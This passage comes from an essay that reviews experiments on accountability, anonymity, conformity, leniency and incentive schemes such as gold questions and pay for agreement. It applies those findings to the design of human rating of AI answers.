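| Hours of study and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours of study and further facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Hours of study and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

With only the hours of study to go on, accountable students made predictions as bold as those of the anonymous students, and with further good evidence they made bolder ones, so caution alone does not explain their behavior. They made more use of whatever they read, whether or not it was worth using. One decided that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, and another that cheerfulness meant superficiality.

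Irrelevant facts also swayed accountable participants more than anonymous ones when they judged, on an 11-point scale, how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser. The anonymous group's average was 2.35 points from the midpoint without the irrelevant facts and 1.45 points with them. The accountable group's average went from 2.55 points from the midpoint to 0.45.

A preference label records only which answer won. Dilution can make that label wrong even when the average rating stays on the right side, because individual ratings vary around the average. Tetlock and Boettger's test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.24 for the grade predictions. If the predictions followed a bell curve, about 9% of the anonymous students and 32% of the accountable ones would have predicted a grade on the wrong side of 3.0 after reading the irrelevant facts. Without those facts, under 1%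 of either group would have done so.

Pairs of AI answers are full of details that, like Robert's tennis, are irrelevant to whether a claim is true, such as length, headings, a friendly opening and a confident tone. A rater who expects to explain a choice may feel obliged to comment on each of them. In the investment example, an unaccountable rater who has done the sum might just pick B, while an accountable one might do the sum, then credit A for encouragement, clear layout and attention to the user's feelings, and end up about equally likely to choose either answer.

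Three things weaken the comparison. Robert did not exist, so no prediction about him was strictly right or wrong, although dilution is clearly a mistake in similar experiments with balls drawn from urns. People may also assume that an experimenter who mentions tennis has a reason for doing so. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger examined this possibility in 1996. Finally, if a requester's instructions count tone and layout as part of quality, a rater who weighs them is following the instructions.

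The advertising staff, who gave uninformative research less weight, were experienced and familiar with this kind of evidence. That may be why they did better than the students who were told about Robert's tennis. Raters who know which features of an answer bear on its truth might likewise give less weight to irrelevant ones.

### What reviews and later experiments add

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the early research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. The conditions for self-critical thinking that Tetlock described to Beck come from this review: early notice of accountability, and a legitimate, well-informed audience that wants accuracy and whose views people do not know. Lerner and Tetlock add that the audience should care more about how people reach a judgment than about what they conclude.

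But careful students still overrated Robert's tennis. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) therefore proposed a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or increases it. The experiments add one case to the predictions from theory: accountability can make raters less accurate when something irrelevant on the screen looks like a good reason for a rating.

A small group of researchers produced much of the early evidence. Hall and colleagues report that a 1998 search of management and psychology research found fewer than 50 references to accountability, about half of them by five researchers and their colleagues. Tetlock took part in most of the experiments described so far, so later work by other people is valuable.

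Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour. The most common finding was that accountable people take longer to decide. They warned that behavioural findings do not always carry over to public administration.

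The review does not measure how large the benefits are. For each outcome, Aleksovska and colleagues counted a positive effect as 1, no effect as 0 and a negative effect as −1, then averaged the scores, so two positive results and one null result give 0.67. An experiment with 40 people counts as much as one with 4,000, and an improvement of one percentage point counts as much as one of ten. The review includes 26 tests of decision quality, but a requester deciding whether to pay for reviewers would need to know the size of the improvement.

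*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) also cites the same review for the finding that about 83% of the psychological research took place in laboratories and 73% of it used students. The effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals, which may be partly because students tend to be unusually compliant. Experienced raters resemble professionals in doing the same task repeatedly, so the effects on them will probably be smaller too.

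The 2022 paper also reports three experiments modelled on the Mr Grey case. Participants in the Netherlands read 18 pieces of evidence about the head of a bankrupt semi-public organisation, half suggesting mismanagement and half suggesting none. They then judged how likely mismanagement was and wrote down the evidence they could remember. In the first two experiments, with 86 students and 77 regulators, the notice of accountability appeared among the other written information. The notice had no effect, and the debriefings suggested that some participants had missed or ignored it.

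In the third experiment, with 85 judges and other legal professionals, the researchers told the accountable group that they would have to explain themselves face to face to peers and professors. This group took more time, remembered more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes about it, but did not reason in a more integrated way. Because both the notice and the participants differed from those in the earlier experiments, the comparison does not prove that the stronger notice caused the improvement, though the missed notices make it likely. The experiment measured accuracy only in recalling the evidence, since nobody could say whether a verdict on the fictional manager was right.

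In the first two experiments, students made twice as many mistakes as the regulators. Nearly half the regulators made none, compared with 8% of the students. Training or familiarity with such cases apparently made a large difference even where accountability had no effect.

Other experiments measured accuracy more directly, with mixed results:

- Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability*, had 247 students take part in a simulated office exercise, watch a videotape and rate the performance they saw, over two sessions. The 2022 paper cites this experiment, along with a meta-analysis by Harari and Rudolph (2017), *The effect of rater accountability on performance ratings*, as evidence that accountability can improve accuracy.
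- Ruscio (2000) asked 112 people to make clinical predictions. Accountability improved their confidence judgments under some conditions but had no connection with accuracy. People who enjoy thinking hard differed from the others in accuracy, which again suggests that it matters who does the judging.
- Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found no benefit either, in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017).

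The last of these studies looks most like a rater's working day. Participants made a series of judgments and had to justify a random selection of them. One experiment used a task that people do best by remembering similar past cases, and the other used a task that they do best by weighing separate pieces of information and adding them up. The researchers thought that having to justify judgments might push people towards explicit rules, which would hurt performance in the first task and help it in the second. Neither effect appeared, and people only became less confident on the trials where they had to give a justification.

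### From one interview to hundreds of ratings

Participants in the classic experiments expected a real conversation, often a taped one. In the 1989 experiment on political opinions, the accountable participants had to give reasons and also signed their names, while the anonymous participants did neither, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. The accountable participants felt more nervous than the anonymous ones but also had more fun, though that enjoyment may well fade over repeated interviews.

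A paid rater more often faces a small chance of review for each rating. Suppose a reviewer asks about 2% of ratings, chosen at random, and a rater completes 300. The rater can expect about six questions and is almost certain (99.8%) to get at least one. But any particular rating has only a 2% chance of being questioned, so the rater has little reason to spend an extra minute on it. A laboratory participant who expects an interview about a single case has a much stronger reason to take that time.

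Raters also have little time for each item. Tetlock and Boettger gave students five minutes to think about each case. A rater who spent that long on each of 300 pairs would need 25 hours. Accountability most often makes people take longer, which lowers a rater's hourly pay when requesters pay by the item. The students received course credit or $4 and lost no pay by taking longer.

Raters also answer to several people at once. Tetlock told Beck that this is normal outside the laboratory and makes simple extrapolation hard. A vendor's reviewer may want ratings that match the guidelines, a project manager may want them quickly, and the requester may want to know which answer is true. None of the core experiments made participants choose between audiences like these.

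The finding on timing probably applies best to rating AI outputs. It appeared in both the personality experiment and the jury experiment, and it is easy to apply, since a requester can announce the review before the rater opens the first pair. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because the studies with repeated judgments or clinical predictions found no gain in accuracy. The dilution effect deserves more attention than it gets, because most AI answers contain a lot of irrelevant detail.

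Keeping the audience's views unknown is harder. A laboratory participant meets the audience once, if at all, while a rater can learn a reviewer's views from corrections, warnings and praise. After a few weeks of feedback, the rater can guess which answers the reviewer will accept, even if they started out as strangers.

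## Experiments with named and anonymous raters

Psychologists have studied carelessness mainly in groups that share a task, and fear of disapproval mainly in experiments on conformity and on how managers rate their staff. The research on managers is especially useful because the experimenters could often compare the ratings with expert scores.

### Effort in a crowd

People tend to make less effort in a group than alone, a habit psychologists call social loafing. In 1981, Williams, Harkins and Latané tested whether people loaf because nobody can tell who did what. They asked people to make as much noise as possible, alone and in groups. People who believed the researchers could measure only a group's total noise made less effort in groups. Those who believed the researchers could always measure each person's noise kept up their effort. Those who believed nobody could ever measure it made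 less effort even when they shouted alone.

The presence of other people therefore mattered less than whether anyone could measure each person's work. Group members also overestimated how hard they had worked, so a requester probably can't detect loafing by asking raters how hard they tried.

People loaf on rating tasks as well as physical ones such as shouting. In two experiments reported in *Cognitive effort in additive task groups* (1985), students evaluated job descriptions. Some believed that they alone were responsible for the evaluations, and others believed that they shared the responsibility. In the first experiment, with 23 men, those who thought they shared it made fewer evaluations and used simpler methods. In the second, with 41 men and women, those who believed they were solely responsible used more of the available information.

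The researchers could not see these methods directly, so they inferred them from mathematical models of each student's ratings. Suppose each description gives a job's pay, hours and distance from campus. A simple model would be

rating = w1 × pay + w2 × hours + w3 × distance

A weight close to zero suggests that the student ignored that feature. If the equation predicts the ratings badly, the student may have weighed the features differently from one job to the next. The ratings of students who judged alone were easier to predict.

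This is close to what happens when a developer collects five labels for the same pair of answers. A rater who knows that four others will see the pair might judge by tone without checking the sum. But the job descriptions had no correct ratings, so the experiments measured effort, not accuracy. Using more information can also make judgments less accurate, as it did for the accountable students who considered Robert's tennis playing.

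Weldon and Gargano found in 1988 that adding accountability to this kind of task reduced loafing among people who shared responsibility. Their result, like the economic argument about bonuses, supports tracing each rating to an account but not publishing names.

Even a rater whose work is traceable may feel that one more opinion hardly matters. *Felt dispensability in groups of coactors* (Weldon and Mustari, 1988) names this feeling in its title and examines shared responsibility and explicit anonymity together. The feeling is often accurate. If five independent raters are each correct 70% of the time, any one rater decides the majority on only 26% of pairs, when the other four split evenly. With nine raters, the figure is 14%. Checking individual ratings gives people a reason to work anyway, and a requester could also avoid telling raters how many others will see the same pair.

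### Agreeing with the other raters

Anonymity might make up for some lost effort if it frees people to disagree. Deutsch and Gerard tested this in 1955 in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, using a task with obvious right answers. They adapted psychologist Solomon Asch's method, in which a participant hears several others answer and then says which of three lines is as long as a given line. The others work for the experimenter, and on 12 of every 18 judgments they all give the same wrong answer.

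Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for following the others in a group. A person may want to meet their expectations (normative influence) or may treat their answers as evidence about the lines (informational influence). Anonymity should weaken normative influence but not informational influence.

The 101 participants were students at New York University. Some sat with three stooges and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and saw lights that supposedly showed three other people's answers. Each person judged two series of lines and had 24 chances to copy a wrong answer.

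Some participants also wrote down their own judgment before learning what the others had chosen. The researchers had some of them write on a pad and wipe it clean after each judgment, some write on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, and some sign the sheet and hand it to the experimenter.

| What participants did before seeing the others' answers | Copied errors, face to face | Copied errors, anonymous |
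|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad and later wiped it clean | Not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Wrote nothing, but could win a prize as a group | Not tested | 12.47 |

Anonymity reduced copying by only about one error in 24. Asch's participants made fewer than one error on average when they judged alone, so most of the copying seems to have continued under anonymity. The comparison probably understates how much anonymity can reduce copying, because many participants did not realise that the others could not identify them. The comparison is also small, with 13 people in each of the two groups that wrote nothing.

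Writing down their judgment first helped people far more than anonymity did. Signing the sheet made no clear difference, perhaps because people with unsigned sheets also felt that others might see what they had written.

This result is consistent with the earlier finding that people defend opinions they have committed to, because in both cases commitment preserves the first judgment. Here that improved accuracy, since almost everyone can match a line correctly when alone. But if a rater's first reaction is to like the flattering answer, commitment would preserve a mistake. It may be best for raters to record their choice after checking the facts and before seeing anyone else's rating.

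Among the anonymous participants who wrote nothing, those who could win a prize copied more than twice as many wrong answers as those who could not. Deutsch and Gerard had told them that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win theatre tickets and that every member's mistakes would count against the group, so copying a wrong answer could only hurt their chances. Yet seven of the 15 people who could win a prize mentioned feeling an obligation to the other members, while nobody in the condition without a prize did. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the increase to the wish to meet expectations, but the prize may also have convinced people that the others were trying hard and were therefore worth copying.

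A team bonus for accuracy could make ratings less accurate if raters can see one another's choices. Showing raters the current majority before they choose could have a similar effect, even if no names appear.

People copied more when they had to judge the lines from memory, which made them less certain. Those who began with the memory series averaged 5.71 copied errors across both series, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. People seemed more willing to give in once they had already done so. Most pairs of AI answers are harder to judge than lines on a card, so raters who discuss difficult pairs during training may keep following the group's opinion on easier ones.

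### How to score a rating

In a performance appraisal, somebody rates how well an employee does their job. Real appraisals rarely have a correct answer, but researchers can film a performance and ask experts to rate it carefully. The researchers then treat the experts' average as the true score and measure how far other raters' scores are from it.

Fredholm (1998), in *Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy*, used a 15-minute film of a teaching assistant giving a lecture. Twelve graduate students in organisational psychology supplied the expert scores, on a scale from 1 to 7. Fredholm then separated two kinds of error. Elevation error is the difference between a rater's average rating and the experts' average:

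E² = (x̄ − t̄)²

Here x̄ is the rater's average and t̄ is the experts'. Dimensional error is what remains once that overall difference is gone, and it shows whether the rater has recognised the lecturer's strengths and weaknesses:

D² = (1/n) Σ [(xj − x̄) − (tj − t̄)]²

In this formula, xj is the rater's score for quality j, tj is the experts' score for it, and n is the number of qualities. The table applies both formulas to the experts' actual scores and those of two invented raters.

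| | Knowledge | Organisation | Delivery | Relevance | Average | E² | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.00 | 5.25 | 3.42 | 4.17 | 4.46 | – | – |
| Generous rater | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5.25 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Muddled rater | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.50 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

The muddled rater gets the average almost exactly right but wrongly rates the lecture as more relevant than knowledgeable. The generous rater scores everything too high but gets the lecture's relative strengths and weaknesses nearly right, which is more useful to anyone trying to improve the lecture.

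A rater's overall generosity doesn't affect preference labels, because giving both answers an extra point leaves the same one ahead. The closest measure to a preference label is differential elevation, which researchers use when a rater judges several people. It measures how accurately the rater separates better performers from worse ones. A finding that accountability changes elevation accuracy, which concerns the overall level of a rater's scores, may therefore provide little evidence about preference labels.

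### Generosity towards the person rated

Leniency means rating someone higher than they deserve. *Leniency Bias in the Performance Appraisal Process* (Chambers, 2003) describes it as the most robust and most studied form of inaccuracy in performance ratings. Raters tend to be more lenient when they must justify their ratings to the person they rated.

Fredholm describes an experiment by Klimoski and Inks (1990) in which people acting as supervisors expected to give feedback face to face, in writing or not at all. Those who expected to meet the subordinate gave higher ratings than those who expected no contact. The supervisors also gave higher ratings to subordinates who had rated themselves highly than to those who had rated themselves poorly.

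Fisher found in 1974 that supervisors who had to answer to their subordinates inflated ratings of poor performance but did not distort ratings of good performance. Inflating only the low ratings can make comparisons between people less accurate, while inflating all ratings equally does not. Suppose two employees deserve 3 and 5, and each rating varies around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The better employee then gets the higher rating 92% of the time. Adding 1.5 points to both ratings doesn't change that percentage, but adding 1.5 points only to the weaker employee's rating reduces it to 64%.

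Some raters inflate scores knowingly. Longenecker, Sims and Gioia (1987) interviewed executives who thought they had the discretion to distort ratings, often to avoid a confrontation, and did not regard the distortions as errors. Banks and Murphy (1985) had already argued that most appraisal research tested whether people could rate accurately and neglected whether they wanted to. Training managers to observe more carefully would achieve little if they already know how good an employee is and choose to write down something else.

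Antonioni (1994) found that employees rated their managers higher in signed ratings than in anonymous ones. This doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, because there was no independent measure of how good the managers were. The signed ratings may have been too kind, or the anonymous ones too harsh.

In Fredholm's experiment, raters judged the same teaching assistant's performance too generously or too severely, depending on how they believed their ratings would be used. Those who believed the ratings would help decide whether the assistant got a better-paid teaching post were too generous, with an average leniency score of 0.70, where zero would mean no leniency. Those who believed the ratings would serve only as feedback were somewhat too severe, at −0.26. Pressure to be kinder would have made the first group's ratings less accurate and might have improved the second group's.

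It is also hard to predict which raters will be generous. Chambers varied whether raters were accountable and whether the people they rated could use a formal grievance policy, and measured traits such as empathy and agreeableness. The results did not fully support any of the predictions about how these traits would combine with the situation.

### Answering to a supervisor

Raters who answer to a supervisor or an experimenter do not need to please the person they rate, but they may try to please the supervisor instead. Mero and Motowidlo showed students videotaped scenes of four simulated subordinates and set each subordinate's true score by varying the proportion of good and bad scenes. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated the subordinates more accurately. According to Fredholm's account of the experiment, accountable raters also paid closer attention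 and took more and better notes than those who believed their ratings were anonymous. Accountable raters who had not been told what ratings to prefer were the most accurate.

The experimenters told other participants that earlier ratings had been too low. In this group, accountable raters gave higher scores than unaccountable ones. Another group heard that earlier raters had scored women unfairly low. Accountability had no effect in that group, possibly because it is hard to justify raising only women's scores.

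Having to justify their ratings in writing made raters more accurate in one condition and encouraged them to inflate ratings in another, depending on what they had heard beforehand. A requester could cause a similar shift by saying that the previous raters had been too hard on friendly answers. Raters who expect a review would have more reason to act on that remark than anonymous raters.

*The social context of accountability*, the Virginia Tech experiment with 191 raters, all women, found that accountability did harm when raters knew the supervisor's view, and found no offsetting benefit. The researcher predicted that accountable raters who did not know the supervisor's view would gain in dimensional accuracy, but they did not.

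Fredholm suggests that the accountability in this experiment may have been too weak. The raters answered to an instructor with a class of 1,200 students, and nobody told them to expect a challenge. That could explain why accountability brought no benefit, but the raters still lowered their scores in response to the supervisor's negative view.

The loss of accuracy was in elevation, the average level of the ratings. This error cancels out in preference labels if the supervisor is equally severe about every answer. It would matter if the supervisor were severe about only one kind of answer, such as those that correct the user.

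Two kinds of accountability together worked better than one. Some of the 191 raters expected both feedback on their justifications and a reward for coming close to the true scores. Unlike other accountable raters who knew the supervisor's view, they did not think less carefully. A requester who cannot hide a preference might reduce this effect by telling raters that they will be rewarded for accuracy.

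An earlier Virginia Tech dissertation, *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), led students to expect that they would have to defend their ratings to one of their professors. It included a control group for the shifts in opinion that Tetlock attributes to accountability, and the results raised questions about his conclusion. Raters also seemed preoccupied with the possibility of giving an unfavourable rating. If that is typical, accountability may work differently when people judge a person than when they discuss the death penalty.

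Fredholm's 120 raters, again all women, expected to meet the teaching assistant and explain their ratings. A third had no other audience. Another third knew that a faculty representative would review their ratings with their names attached, and the rest expected to defend their ratings to the representative in person. Fredholm told each group this before the lecture.

| Accountability to the faculty representative | Elevation error | Memory score |
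|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 0.59 |
| Review of named ratings | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Meeting to defend the ratings | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The memory score is the share of real events in the lecture that raters recognised, minus the share of invented events they accepted. It improved along with elevation accuracy, which suggests that the raters watched more carefully. The named review worked about as well as the meeting and would be much cheaper for a requester to arrange. But dimensional accuracy did not improve, so these raters were no better at telling the lecturer's strengths from the weaknesses.

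The experiment cannot show what anonymity does, because every rater expected to face the person they had rated. Raters of AI outputs also have both answers on the screen, so they have less need to remember them. The closer attention might carry over if raters take the review seriously enough to worry about it.

In *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, Doyle compared anonymous raters with accountable ones. The 150 participants watched videos of four trainers and rated their performance. One group was anonymous, as employees usually are when they rate a supervisor. The other two groups were accountable, one under a condition Doyle calls appeasement-accountability and the other under accuracy-accountability. The accuracy-accountability group differed significantly from the anonymous group in differential elevation, which Doyle interprets as greater accuracy.

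This is the most relevant improvement in the appraisal experiments, because telling four trainers apart is similar to choosing between two answers. But the evidence is weak, because Doyle measured four components of accuracy in three groups, which allows 12 comparisons between pairs of groups. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences between the groups, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be 46%.

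The difference between accuracy-accountability and appeasement-accountability was also close to statistically significant. If that difference is real, comparing all accountable raters as one group with anonymous raters could hide an improvement among some of the accountable ones.

### Which pressures remain when a machine wrote the answer

Anonymity rules in sport, peer review and online markets cover ratings of people who may be able to retaliate. An AI answer cannot confront a rater, file a grievance or give a bad mark in return, so raters should have little reason to overrate a bad answer out of fear. The research on leniency towards employees and managers therefore provides little support for making raters of AI outputs anonymous.

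Anonymity may remove a rater's fear but not their sympathy. All of Fredholm's raters expected to meet the teaching assistant, but they were more generous when the assistant's post was at stake. They may have cared about the assistant's prospects, or expected a more unpleasant meeting. A rater reading about the user who lost money on an investment might similarly choose the comforting answer out of concern for the user. The user usually won't learn who rated the answers, so hiding the rater's name would not change this.

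Anonymity also wouldn't help raters who wrote the prompt and enjoy seeing their own belief confirmed, because that enjoyment doesn't depend on anyone else knowing who they are. Accountability to a reviewer who cares about the facts might help.

An AI answer may also include something like a self-appraisal, such as an assurance that the calculation has been checked. In Klimoski and Inks's study, supervisors gave higher ratings to people who thought well of themselves, but they were judging humans, some of whom they expected to meet. The finding doesn't show whether a chatbot's confidence has a similar effect, and making raters anonymous seems unlikely to settle that question.

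Raters are still under just as much pressure to agree with the requester, and a pseudonym gives them little protection if the requester can still drop their account. They would be better protected if a separate reviewer could trace and check the ratings, while the people who care which chatbot wins saw only the combined results.

Collecting every rating before any discussion begins can remove pressure from other raters. Loafing is harder to prevent because it doesn't require an audience. A rater who compares hundreds of answers for a stranger, knowing that others will label the same pairs, has about as much reason to loaf as anyone in these experiments.

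## Experiments on what raters are scored for

A requester who can trace ratings to an account still has to decide what to check. They could ask raters how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or compare the judgment with one known to be correct (outcome accountability). For most pairs of AI answers, no correct judgment is known, so requesters also compare raters with one another. That gives raters who want a good score a reason to predict what others will say, even though the others may be wrong.

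### Answering for the method or for the result

Early laboratory experiments mostly favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge the attitudes of others and measured how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Patil and colleagues report that process accountability improved this match. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that people who answer for their method feel safe as long as they can defend it, while people who answer for the result may become too tense to think flexibly. They compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter without explaining how.

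Patil and colleagues see a flaw in many of these comparisons, including this one. People who were accountable for their method expected an interview about it, which may have made them feel respected. People who were accountable for their results met nobody, and all they could gain was a bonus. If a requester replaced error counts with friendly interviews and ratings improved, the cause might be the friendliness rather than the change in what raters were accountable for.

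*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found in three experiments that process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in simple tasks but not in complex ones. In the complex tasks, unlike the simple ones, the meaning of one piece of information depended on the others. Rating a chatbot's answer is often complex in this sense, because a confident tone makes a correct answer better but a false one worse. A rater who has to defend a method might give confidence a fixed number of points because that is easy to explain.

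The evidence on simple tasks is not solid either, because *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit.

### Ten months of forecasting

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared process and outcome accountability over a much longer period. The experiment took place in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could update their forecasts until the answer was known. Everyone first took 90 minutes of training in good forecasting habits, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be held accountable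 for their accuracy, their method or both.

Forecasters who answered for accuracy received Brier scores:

Brier score = Σ (forecast probability − result)²

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and the result is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Someone who gave 75% to the outcome that happened and 25% to the alternative scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst.

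Forecasters who were held accountable for their method received up to 100 points. Half the points depended on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years: updating forecasts, linking to evidence, opening news stories and writing comments. Trained forecasters from outside the experiment awarded the other half by judging how useful the written justifications were, without seeing the writers' names. For the mixed group, method and accuracy scores counted equally.

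The table shows how accurate each group's average forecast was. For each score, the last column gives a fixed probability that would earn that score on questions with two possible outcomes.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the average forecast | Equivalent probability given to the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Accuracy and method | 0.297 | 61% |
| Method | 0.330 | 59% |
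| Nothing (a separate group) | 0.411 | 55% |

Individuals who answered for accuracy and those who answered for method did about equally well on questions from early in the season, but the accuracy group pulled ahead on later ones. Individuals in the mixed group kept pace with the accuracy group throughout. An hour-long laboratory session would have missed the later lead, which may be part of the reason the early experiments favoured process accountability. The difference between individuals was small, at about 0.018 on the Brier score over the whole season.

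The comparison with unaccountable forecasters looks more impressive but is less reliable. Chang and colleagues note that they did not randomly assign people to that group and that its members had no training. Lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, because another untrained group that was held accountable for accuracy scored 0.269. But the unaccountable forecasters also received no feedback, so they had little chance to learn from how their forecasts turned out. Some of the benefit may therefore come from feedback rather than accountability.

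The method group did worst of the three, which is odd because forecasters who reported using the recommended habits were more accurate in every group. Rewarding a habit may produce more of it without the care that used to come with it. Chang and colleagues accept that better guidelines might have helped, but they based theirs on three years of data, more than most requesters have. A requester who scored raters on minutes per pair or explanation length might get slower, wordier raters who are no more accurate.

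Process accountability did help forecasters share what they knew, by making their justifications more persuasive. When other forecasters read a justification from the method group, they changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the mixed group and 8.2% for the accuracy group. These changes improved the forecast 85% of the time, regardless of which group the justification came from.

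Chang and colleagues think the tournament suited outcome accountability because every question eventually had a clear answer. Forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy received new scores about three times a month. But a rater who marks one AI answer as better than another usually doesn't find out whether that was right.

### Gold questions

The closest thing to outcome accountability in AI rating is the gold question, an item with a known answer. Raters who get enough of these right receive a bonus or keep their jobs.

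A few gold questions are a poor test of whether a rater is careful. If a bonus requires correct answers to two gold questions with two options each, a rater who clicks at random earns it 25% of the time, and a rater who is right 90% of the time misses it 19% of the time. With twenty such questions and a pass mark of sixteen, the random clicker passes 0.6% of the time and the careful rater fails 4% of the time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends using between a few tens and a hundred. It also shows that raters who understand the rules have a reason to reduce their effort until they are only fairly sure of passing, so adding gold questions helps more slowly than it would if effort were fixed.

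Liu and colleagues tested gold questions on 90 paid raters, who each chose the safer AI answer in nine pairs. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and raters who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. Half the raters saw gold pairs that looked like all the others, while the rest saw the same two pairs with a line that identified them as an attention check and stated which answer to select.

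| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy on other pairs, raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Stated which answer to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Gold questions that raters couldn't recognise seem to have separated careful raters from careless ones better. But each rater judged only seven other pairs, so even the larger gap amounts to less than one pair per rater. All 90 raters got some kind of gold question, so the experiment can't show whether gold questions made anyone more accurate. The standard for accuracy was also fairly weak, since a choice counted as "correct" if it matched an earlier human label and an AI reward model agreed with it.

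Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to help choose the gold questions. They picked the pairs on which the model's confidence was highest, and suggest that experts could then filter them. That expert check is essential for sycophancy, because a reward model that has learned to score flattery highly may rank a flattering answer above a true one with high confidence. The resulting gold question would take a bonus away from raters who chose the true answer. A requester could instead write gold pairs like the investment example, in which the warm answer gets the sum wrong. Raters would then lose money by rewarding flattery, at least until they learned to recognise these pairs.

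Gold questions work badly where careful people disagree. Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer answer A, and so does the requester's expert. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 60% of the time and a random clicker 50% of the time, so the two are hard to tell apart. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking instead whether raters make the same choice when they see a pair again. If a careful rater always does and a random clicker does half the time, a few repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart. However, a rater who always picks the more flattering answer would also pass this check.

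Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, object that checking enough work against known answers wastes a great deal of effort on large projects. They also relay a worry from David Evans, then at the online education company Udacity, that students who grade one another's homework may grade carefully during a screening test and then relax. Raters may therefore not stay as accurate as they were on an entry test.

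### Fourteen schemes for crowd workers

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, tested many of these ideas side by side. They hired crowd workers through an online labour market for a content analysis task, which involved examining some material and answering five questions about what it contained. They tried fourteen schemes for motivating the workers, some social and some financial. 2,055 workers completed the task, and those in the control group answered 2.08 of the five questions correctly on average.

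| Scheme | Change from control | Average number right out of five |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | – | 2.08 |
| Notice that answers would be reviewed | −0.05 | 2.03 |
| Penalty for disagreeing with the majority | +0.46 | 2.54 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum instruction | +0.47 | 2.55 |

Telling workers that their work would be reviewed, the simplest form of accountability in the experiment, had no effect. Written notices also had no effect on students or regulators in the Dutch experiments. Workers may have doubted that anyone would check, which would leave them little reason to slow down.

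The two schemes that worked both attached money to the task and led workers to think about how other people would answer. The other schemes generally had weak effects. A gain of almost half a question is very unlikely to be luck, even with fourteen schemes tested, if the workers were divided about evenly into groups of roughly 140. Workers under the best schemes still got only about half the questions right. Results varied a lot with question difficulty, and workers in India did worse than workers in the United States whatever the scheme.

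### How pay for agreement can punish the truth

The success of the majority penalty is surprising, because paying raters for agreement can give them a reason to hide what they know, especially when few others know it. Suppose 80% of raters will miss an error in an AI answer, and a requester pays each rater 10 cents for matching a randomly chosen peer. A rater who spots the error and reports it matches the peer 20% of the time and earns 2 cents on average. If the same rater stays silent, they match 80% of the time and earn 8 cents on average.

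This requires the rater to suspect that most people will miss the error. A rater who thinks the error is obvious will report it and lose the money, and may then learn not to report similar errors.

Paying raters for agreement can also reward honesty. Suppose two raters judge a pair of answers independently, each is right 70% of the time, and neither answer is more likely beforehand to be the better one. A rater who reports honestly matches an honest peer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, while one who reports the opposite matches 42% of the time, so honesty pays, though not by much. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for people who rank several items, and suggest using it for human feedback on AI answers. The central condition is that whichever of two items a rater finds better, a peer is more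 likely to agree than disagree.

The proof assumes that raters' errors depend only on how good the items are, so swapping two equally good items would not affect those errors. Flattery can violate this assumption. If most raters are drawn to a warm tone, a rater who sees that the warm answer is false should expect a peer to disagree.

Several things may have made agreement a good guide to the truth in the 2011 experiment. The control group got only 42% of the questions right, so workers could probably improve a lot by being more careful. They also judged alone and could not copy each other, whereas Deutsch and Gerard's participants copied more errors when their group could win a prize. The easiest way to predict answers they could not see was to work out the answer themselves. Wrong answers may also have been spread across several options. If 42% of people choose the right answer to a five-option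 question and the rest divide evenly among the other options, the right answer matches a random peer's 42% of the time and each wrong answer less than 15%.

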